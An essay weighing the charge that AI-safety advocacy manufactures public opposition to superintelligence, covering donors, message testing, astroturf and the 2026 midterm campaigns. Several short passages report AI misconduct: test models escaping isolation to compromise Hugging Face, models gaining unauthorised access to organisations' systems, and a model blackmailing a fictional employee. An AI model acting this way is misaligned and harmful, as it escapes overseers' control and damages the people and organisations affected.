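# The objection that AI safety campaigners manufacture public opposition just as industry manufactures support

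## The public buy-in test and the charge that both sides manufacture opinion

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would outperform every human at nearly all mental work. Several leading AI companies intend to build it. Many scientists, politicians and campaigners want the law to ban this, and some of them would lift the ban only if certain conditions were met. One of these conditions, the public buy-in test, is that the public strongly supports going ahead.

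One worry about the test is that AI companies could buy or fake the support it requires. Critics reply that donors and campaigners who fear AI also run advertising, pay video makers and publish polls, and so produce opposition much as a company would produce support. From this symmetry objection, they conclude that neither side may call the other's public backing fake.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

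The best-known wording of the test comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

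The statement has drawn more than 70,000 signatures, some of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists early signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

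The statement defines neither condition. It does not specify what share of the public would count as strong buy-in, whether the public means Americans or everyone, whether a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote should measure support, or who would decide that the condition had been met. It also leaves "broad scientific consensus" undefined. The Institute does define superintelligence, but inconsistently. Beside the statement, it refers to AI that beats all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the press release only on "most cognitive tasks".

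The word's meaning has since become even looser. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A pollster who asks Americans about superintelligence can no longer be sure that they are picturing a machine that outthinks everyone rather than a chatbot.

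The vagueness drew immediate criticism. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts an exchange between the policy writer Dean Ball and Max Tegmark, the Institute's president. Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy would be unpleasant to sign. The word "until" troubled him most, because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply called for never building superintelligence. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out.

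Tegmark's analogy is a fair defence of vague demands in general, because legislators can supply the details later. It is weaker for the buy-in condition, where the missing detail is the yardstick itself. Whoever later decides what counts as strong support also decides, in large part, whether the public has given it. Nor is the Institute a neutral umpire. It released a national poll together with the statement, and in February 2026 it started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The same organisation therefore proposed the test, took an early measurement and paid to influence later ones. (In the poll's best-known result, 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, which bears on the scientific condition more than on the public one.)

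### Manufactured support and the three strengths of the objection

Defenders of the test fear manufactured support because once a company had met the scientific condition, only public opinion would stand between it and an enormously valuable product. thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, who remembers hearing at the company that "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person), since an angry public might not let them build it. Selling can be honest, but AI also makes dishonest methods easier. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* warns of "fabricated grassroots consensus", a false appearance of wide agreement among ordinary people that coordinated AI systems could create. Kastner, a contributor to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a superintelligence that nudges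 people all over the internet, fitting each message to what it has learned about that person's emotional triggers. This last scenario is speculative, and the test could not help by then because the superintelligence would already exist.

The symmetry objection directs the same suspicion at AI safety campaigners, and it comes in three strengths. The mildest is that both sides campaign, which is clearly true. AI investors pay for election advertising, and groups worried about AI pay YouTube presenters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This refutes the lazy argument that opposition to AI is spontaneous while support for it is bought, but it refutes little else, because campaigning is an ordinary part of how the public makes up its mind.

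A stronger version of the charge holds that both sides deceive the public about equally. That claim needs comparative evidence. One misleading advertisement from each side would show that both have misled people, but not that they do so equally often, reach equally many people, or hide equally important matters.

At full strength the objection concludes that public opinion cannot decide the matter, because a poll or a vote would only record which campaign worked better. Equal deceit is not enough for that conclusion. The deceit must also have moved a large number of people, and there must be no workable way to tell their opinions from everyone else's. Someone could grant that both camps mislead to the same degree and still think that most people formed their views elsewhere. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, took roughly this line in Roytburg (2025), *You don't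 hate AI because of genuine dislike*: people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, he argued, while the billionaires who fund AI safety talk about other things. (The occasion was an accusation by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Sacks aimed it at one side only, which makes it a relative of the symmetry objection and not an instance of it.)

### Manufactured opinion, astroturf and open persuasion

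Opinion is manufactured when it comes from hidden sponsorship, false identities or misleading content, and people would not hold it if they knew how it came about. Suppose a woman believes a new restaurant is the best in town because she read forty glowing reviews, but the owner wrote them all. If she would drop the belief on learning this, her opinion is manufactured.

Astroturf, named after the brand of artificial grass, is a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. For example, a supermarket chain that wants planning permission might pay thirty strangers to bring handmade signs to a town meeting and pose as members of a residents' group that does not exist.

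Open persuasion is argument from a sponsor that gives its name and does not mislead. When a dentists' association puts up a poster urging people to floss, readers know who is talking and can take that into account. If the poster changes their minds, the association has caused their new opinion but has not manufactured it.

Both halves of the definition of manufactured opinion matter. A man who already agreed with an anonymous advertisement before he saw it has encountered a hidden sponsor, but his opinion does not depend on the concealment. The second half is also harder to check, because it depends on what people would think if they knew more, and the only direct way to find out is to tell them and ask again. Astroturf is easier to establish because it is a fact about a campaign, not about what its audience thinks. An astroturf campaign may also fail to produce any opinion.

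Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as the restaurant example. Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to the AI industry, advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* traced the list mainly to advertisements on Google and Meta that had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and drawn 10 to 12 million views by early March. The people on the list appear to be real, and many may well want American AI to "beat China", as the advertisements put it. But the word "grassroots" is misleading, and it makes the case resemble astroturf. Transformer also found spin on the other side. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a technology company then worth $380 billion. The donor's name was public, but the slogan obscured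 the fact that it was a large technology company.

### Who paid, who was misled, and what is true

Arguments about these campaigns tend to mix up three questions: who paid for a message, whether it deceived its audience, and whether the belief it spread is true.

Public records can show who paid for a campaign if the law requires disclosure. A super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, must name its donors. A 501(c)(4), a non-profit that may campaign on issues, need not, so people often call its money dark money. Payment is only indirectly relevant to deception. A group's claims can be true or false whether or not it names its donors, but secrecy denies its audience a fact that might have made them more careful.

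Neither answer settles what is true. Adelstein told Roytburg that AI developers themselves put some probability on human extinction, and that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it". By the same reasoning, a venture capitalist paying to spread the claim that AI will create jobs does not make that claim false.

The statement's two conditions usefully separate these questions. Whether superintelligence would be safe is a factual question, which the signatories leave to scientists, while the public's role is to consent or refuse. Deception therefore undermines the buy-in condition even when the message is correct, because people who agree under a false impression have not agreed to what is actually being proposed. Who funded the message matters less in itself, and mainly as a clue to where deception might be.

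### The organisations

AI-risk advocacy is paid or organised work to persuade the public or officials that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and should be restricted. Much of its money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Many of the movement's donors prioritise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

- Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that used the name Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change; it began, as GiveWell (2017) explains, as a partnership between that charity evaluator and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
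- The Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014, organised the Statement on Superintelligence and funds online videos about AI safety.
- ControlAI is a British non-profit that pays established YouTube creators to make videos about the danger of superintelligence.
- The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence letter in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.
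- Public First is a network of political funds for candidates who want to regulate AI; two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, and Public First Action is its advocacy group.

An industry campaign is persuasion that AI companies, their executives or their investors pay for, to win support for AI or for light regulation.

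- Leading the Future is a super PAC network that began in August 2025 with the stated aim, in Fortune (2025), of opposing policies that "stifle innovation"; its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* sets out.
- Build American AI is its 501(c)(4) offshoot, which runs advertising on issues and does not have to name donors.
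- Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4) that promotes President Trump's AI agenda under a former White House aide, Taylor Budowich; it claimed $100 million, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* could find no record of political spending nearly three months after its launch.

Anthropic belongs on both lists. It builds the Claude models and competes with OpenAI at the frontier, but it has also given $40 million to Public First Action in two gifts. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift may be used to influence an election. That restriction applies to Anthropic's own money, but a large gift for one purpose can free other donors' money for another. The company also took early investment from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both major donors to AI safety. Industry-side groups accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic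 over its competitors.

### From the statement to the midterm elections

- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute's statement is online, and plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, shares it on a forum the same day.
- 29 October 2025: Build American AI prepares its first advertising. The heads of Leading the Future promise to challenge "misinformation" from "ideological groups", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).
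- 10 December 2025: Leading the Future releases its first candidate advertisements, one for a Texas Republican and one against Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for his work on AI safety rules.
- 12 February 2026: Anthropic makes its first $20 million gift to Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) cites the dangers of misuse and of AI systems that act outside their users' control.
- 30 March 2026: Budowich's group announces its $100 million plan, as Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reports.
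- June 2026: Bores loses his Democratic primary for Congress after both networks spend heavily on the race.
- July 2026: Anthropic gives Public First Action a further $20 million on 21 July. Late in the month OpenAI discloses that models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then discloses three cases in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, incidents that MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* summarises.
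- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announces his resignation and accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reach more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic safety team, publicly agrees with him. Some observers take Hubinger's remarks for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes. Coxon denies that his own warning is a marketing stunt.
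- 23 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with no provision for public buy-in to lift the ban in the accounts of MeriTalk or of the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the midterm elections decisively, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, read the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Both AI networks claim success. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates win, and so do 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future backed, with two of its races still uncalled in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates stood in safe seats, so its higher rate is poor evidence that its advertising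 persuaded more voters.

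## The case that opposition to AI has been manufactured

By the 2026 midterm elections, distrust of AI was strong enough to worry politicians. Some critics say a handful of rich donors created that distrust. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, traced the donors, and David Sacks used her research to make a political accusation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in AI companies, makes a separate argument about how campaigners choose their messages.

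None of the three sets out the whole case, but their claims combine into an argument with four premises:

1. A few donors with a shared outlook pay for most AI-risk advocacy.
2. Professionals choose its messages for their power to move people.
3. The audience does not know who paid for what it hears.
4. Without the campaigns, the public would think differently about AI.

The accusers have good documentary evidence of the concentrated funding and the message design. Their evidence that audiences don't know about these is patchy, and they mostly infer that public opinion would be different without the campaigns.

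### A few donors and hundreds of organisations

Weiss-Blatt began with 2023, when two open letters about the dangers of AI made headlines around the world. Her review of that year, Techdirt's *2023*, reported that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars since 2014 into what she called the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She took her figures from the funders' websites and public donation databases, and left out money for nearer problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. By her account, the Center for AI Safety got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy.

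Her total then grew. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that her counts of $500 million and, later, $883 million had both omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it brought either count above $1 billion. In her next annual review, Techdirt's *2024*, she put the total at $1.6 billion and wrote of hundreds of organisations. Roytburg quotes her as concluding that this "inflated ecosystem" is "not a grassroots movement. It's a top down one."

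The concentration of funding among a few donors is the best-documented part of the accusation. Open Philanthropy's reply to Roytburg defended its motives and did not dispute the sums. But the jump from half a billion dollars to over a billion came from a single $665 million gift of cryptocurrency, which Weiss-Blatt calls a "shitcoin" donation in the title of one of her articles.

Such totals also don't show how much money was spent on persuasion. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) lists Open Philanthropy grants that include $97 million for a technology think tank at Georgetown University and $30 million for safety work at OpenAI. For most of the past decade, the donors were also trying to convince elite institutions, and the Philadelphia Inquirer describes videos for ordinary viewers as a change of strategy.

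It is harder to establish whether the movement is "top down" than who funds it. The best evidence of coordination is a grant that Weiss-Blatt (2026) cites in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the harms of technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among organisations worried about existential risk. But Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, a protest group whose members went on trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, as a loose band of volunteers without wealthy backers. Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that the field as a whole is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks claim.

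### Messages chosen for their effect

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter to his readers, Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but thinks they are wrong. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". According to Ng, campaigners found that the extinction argument failed to persuade people, that AI in warfare and damage to the environment worked better, and that job loss and harm to children moved people to act. He agrees that all of these issues deserve serious attention, but he distrusts campaigners who take up whichever one is most persuasive. He fears a repeat of what happened with nuclear power. Oil companies, he says, spread exaggerated fears about it, and the shortage of reactors led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

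Ng accuses businesses as well as non-profits. He says big AI companies exaggerate danger to block free open-source competitors, and that other businesses blame AI for layoffs that had different causes.

His evidence is a "large study" by a UK group, and he credits the newsletter AI Panic with finding it. The newsletter's directory entry, Reletter's *AI PANIC*, lists an article on a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* The study is very probably a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements.

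*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a trial in which Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored highest on the trial's index at 100, job loss scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

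Job loss was therefore a middling message in this trial. Ng's remark about jobs and children fits another test better. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, whose co-authors include the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, reports how 1,063 people assessed a set of messages. Messages about jobs and children had the highest potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

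Earlier tests focused on extinction. *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch residents, that tested whether media items made them rate human extinction as more likely. According to Ben's Bites, a newsletter that summarised Weiss-Blatt's early articles, the groups Campaign for AI Safety and Existential Risk Observatory looked for the most convincing narratives and tailored them by age, gender and politics.

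Ng is right that campaigners test messages, and Social Change Lab was open about the purpose. Its Manifund funding appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders "can use immediately". But the appeal differs from Ng's description because Social Change Lab took for granted that most people already worry about AI, and wanted to find out how to get them to act on it. None of the big donors Weiss-Blatt names are among the recent funders it lists, which include the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund.

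Testing a message does not make it misleading. A charity that wants drivers to slow down may learn that photographs of children work better than statistics, but using the photographs is still honest. Campaigners mislead people when their public concern hides a different private one. The LessWrong post comes close to recommending this. Its author, a technology founder new to AI safety, wants campaigners to lead with data centres, children and livelihoods, and writes: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." The author also wants the public to understand the bigger risks eventually, and one newcomer's post does not establish the movement's strategy. Still, a parent who joined a campaign about chatbots and children might reasonably want to know that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

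### Sponsors the audience does not know

The best-known evidence of discreet sponsorship is an October 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created, was paying the salaries of AI experts on temporary placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators leading on AI legislation under then majority leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

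The law allows non-profits to pay for such placements. But David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, told Politico that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to their funder. Other critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms such as bias to licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

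Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and called the idea that its funders or grantees acted for financial gain "misguided". Politico found a 2022 document that complicates these answers. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

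Horizon was influential, but it placed its fellows with officials. A dozen advisers in the right jobs could reshape a bill without changing any voter's opinion of AI.

A more recent charge concerns journalism, which does reach the public. The Tarbell Center pays reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms, and The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* names NBC News, TIME and The Guardian among those newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* traces the money to Open Philanthropy, which the Tarbell Center identifies as its largest donor. The sponsor is therefore easy to find, but few readers look up who pays a reporter. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues more mildly that journalists should tell their audience how much effective altruism and the related rationality movement shape the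 debate.

In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, for information about their funding. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing its donors, which raised the question of whether Musk was behind it. Both groups denied that Musk funded them, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. The subpoenas show that OpenAI suspected a secret donor, but they do not prove that there was one.

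Misleading content could manufacture an opinion even if every sponsor were known. Weiss-Blatt accuses *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, of doing this. In the film, the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish says that an Anthropic model which blackmailed a fictional employee "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that Anthropic's researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts to get this result. If so, the film left out a fact that most viewers would have wanted to know.

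Her second example is weaker. Connor Leahy, who is associated with ControlAI, says in the film that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because consumer protection, civil rights and other laws already apply to AI. But Leahy was talking about developing AI, and most of those laws govern how people use it.

### What people would otherwise think

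A campaign can have few donors, well-tested messages and obscure sponsors without changing anyone's mind. Sacks is the accuser who says outright that this one changed public opinion. In his X post of November 2025, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires and their "propaganda money". He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research for the funding and on a comparison of polls in China and the United States for the effect on the public, but the two countries differ in far more than their AI campaigns.

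Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought a new round of accusations. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) reposted an editorial from the site Issues & Insights, which argues that the panic over AI "can't be organic" because, as a rule of public relations, no story suddenly becomes hot by accident. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* also treated Coxon's appearance in the media "out of nowhere" as suspicious.

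Sudden attention is poor evidence of a hidden organiser. The editorial itself mentions warnings from Stephen Hawking twelve years earlier and from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2023, so the alarm was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread when so many others had not. If donors could make a story spread at will, the earlier warnings should have spread too. A publicist may still have helped Coxon, but the speed at which the warning spread doesn't show that.

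The accusers also contradict one another. Sacks says donors bought distrust by warning of "Godlike" AI, while Ng says the extinction argument failed and "our community beat it back". The message tests support Ng's account, and Weiss-Blatt wrote in her headline on one of them that "Doomsday Warnings" neither concerned nor mobilised the public. The tests measured willingness to act, so extinction warnings may have caused some unease without getting anyone to sign a petition. But if the warnings mostly failed, the half billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt first counted poorly explains public hostility, because her definition excluded money for worries about jobs, privacy and fairness.

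Even proof that the campaigns changed opinion would not be enough to show that the opposition was manufactured, since people might keep their new opinion after learning who paid for the campaigns. Suppose a bookkeeper first reads about AI and job losses in an article by a donor-funded reporter, and then sees her firm replace half her department with software. She might never have thought about the subject without the article, but learning who paid the reporter would probably not change her mind. Weiss-Blatt, Sacks and Ng base their case on grants, message tests and polls, none of which shows how people like her would react to learning about the funding.

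## The case that the two sides are not equivalent

Defenders of AI-risk advocacy rarely deny that a few rich people pay for much of it, but they argue that this doesn't make it equivalent to an industry campaign. Some point to the industry's larger budgets, or to the fake accounts that have promoted its views. Others argue that the two sides would differ even if they had equal money and used equally honest methods, because of what each stands to gain, who is giving the warnings, whether the warnings are true, and who else would have paid for them.

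### What each side stands to gain

An AI company profits from public approval, which brings customers and keeps regulators away. Donors who fund warnings about AI, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, make no money if the public turns against it. The company's financial interest therefore gives listeners a reason to distrust its praise of AI, and they lack that reason when a philanthropist criticises AI.

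Some critics reply that fear is good for the companies too, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their employees from voicing it, and that the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign to talk. When the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with AI company staff about existential risk, he noted that such interviews are usually with people who have already left. He blames this on cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

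If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, it would have put plenty of it in the prospectus for its stock market listing. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only a brief mention of existential risk and thought that Anthropic played the danger down. But Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out that the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". US companies have to warn investors about serious risks, though, so the list is weak evidence that Anthropic was boasting.

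A better rejoinder is that the donors are not outsiders to the industry. Several have documented ties to Anthropic:

- Tallinn led an early funding round in 2021 that raised $124 million and valued the company at $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). The size of his stake is not public, and later rounds have diluted it, but Anthropic listed in 2026 at $1.5 trillion.
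- Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025. Their spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* recounts.
- Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*
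- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The pledges are not binding. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his own holding at about 240 million shares, so the charitable ones add little to his power, but they show that a donor can give shares away without freeing their votes from the company's leadership.

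Careers also depend on the cause. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that such work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". If donors stopped believing that AI was dangerous, many people at organisations like Redwood would need new jobs.

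Berger also insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Most of the money it has given so far came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. But Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to become one of the two main channels for the new wealth from AI listings. That wealth rises and falls with the companies' valuations. In early 2026 Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, estimated the Anthropic founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, about a third of their value at the listing. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those valuations.

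These ties are a reason for suspicion, but not obviously of scaremongering. A non-profit that hopes for gifts of Anthropic shares has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. Karnofsky has observed that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups that might review its safety claims. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, complains that the money makes the movement too timid, and accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

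Critics who say that donors profit from alarm also need to show that the resulting rules would help Anthropic more than they hurt it. That could be true of expensive testing requirements that a rich company can afford and a small competitor cannot, but it is much less plausible for a ban on superintelligence. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A shareholder who funds a campaign to forbid this is probably making himself poorer. The defence that donors have no financial motive is therefore stronger for campaigners who want a ban than for groups whose proposals Anthropic supports.

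### Warnings from inside the companies

People who give something up to deliver a warning are less likely to be lying for gain. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Robert O'Callahan enjoyed his work at Google but resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about a world in peril, according to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*.

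Others issued warnings while keeping their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior people in the field usually worry more.

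Some of these insiders gave up little by speaking out. Hubinger and Marks spoke openly while employed, and Amodei himself said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. They hardly seem to have been defying their employer, and their openness counts against thezvi's claim that Anthropic keeps its worried staff quiet. Coxon gave up more, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He was predicting what competition would do, and insiders have less of an advantage in making predictions than in reporting what they have seen.

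Critics mainly object that the witnesses know one another and share funders. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Within 15 minutes of his announcement, three professional advocates had shared it: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to share it worked for Coefficient.

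*Follow the Power*, from the pseudonymous newsletter Amuse on X, supports David Sacks's account of the affair and adds that a fund associated with Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) also sees a planned operation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he writes that Coxon feared AI long before he worked in the industry and chose when to go public with his network's support. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

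Coxon's statements about outside help support his critics' case. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered "Not at all". He later said he had decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had worked with him on media appearances. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. If the report is right, his answer to Baier was incomplete at best.

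Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, dismisses the talk of conspiracy. He argues that no astroturf campaign can get more than 100 million views in a day, because if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image". This is a good reply to the claim that donors bought the public's reaction, but not to the report about the communications firm.

A shared network reduces the number of independent witnesses. If ten friends learned from the same engineer that a dam was unsafe, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten strangers who each inspected it. Resignations are also a skewed sample, because researchers who think AI is safe have no reason to quit and announce it. Many researchers put the risk of extinction far below Hubinger's figure, and some put it at zero.

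But the network explains only part of this concern. Computertrends reports that several thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter for a "managed slowdown" after the Hugging Face attack, too many to belong to one circle of friends and scholarship holders. It is also unclear whether the network caused its members' fears, since people who already worry about AI will naturally seek out others who do and apply for their grants. The resignations are therefore good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that many people reached it independently.

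### Why a paid-for claim can be true

Matthew Adelstein replies to Sacks that a risk is no less real because some wealthy people believe in it. He accuses Sacks of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. A locksmith who tells you that your front door is easy to force would profit from selling you a new lock, but the door may still be easy to force, and you can find out by having someone try it. His interest is a reason to check what he says, not to conclude that he is wrong.

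The source does matter when people can't check a claim themselves. If you have only the locksmith's word, his interest should make you less confident in it, and that is not a fallacy. Most people are in this position with superintelligence. In his remarks to Roytburg, Adelstein addressed the problem by pointing to AI developers, who have the opposite interest and still see a danger.

Coxon's critics mostly avoid treating his connections as proof that he is wrong. Townhall conceded that the connections do not necessarily disprove his claims, and Pirate Wires did not dispute what he said about the risks.

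Critics can accept all of this and still press the charge, because the public buy-in test concerns consent. A surgeon might persuade a patient to have an operation by exaggerating the danger of waiting and hiding that he owns the clinic. Even if the patient needs the operation, the patient has not given informed consent. Truth helps the campaigners only indirectly, because people who learn who paid for a message and then look into it are more likely to keep believing it if the evidence is good.

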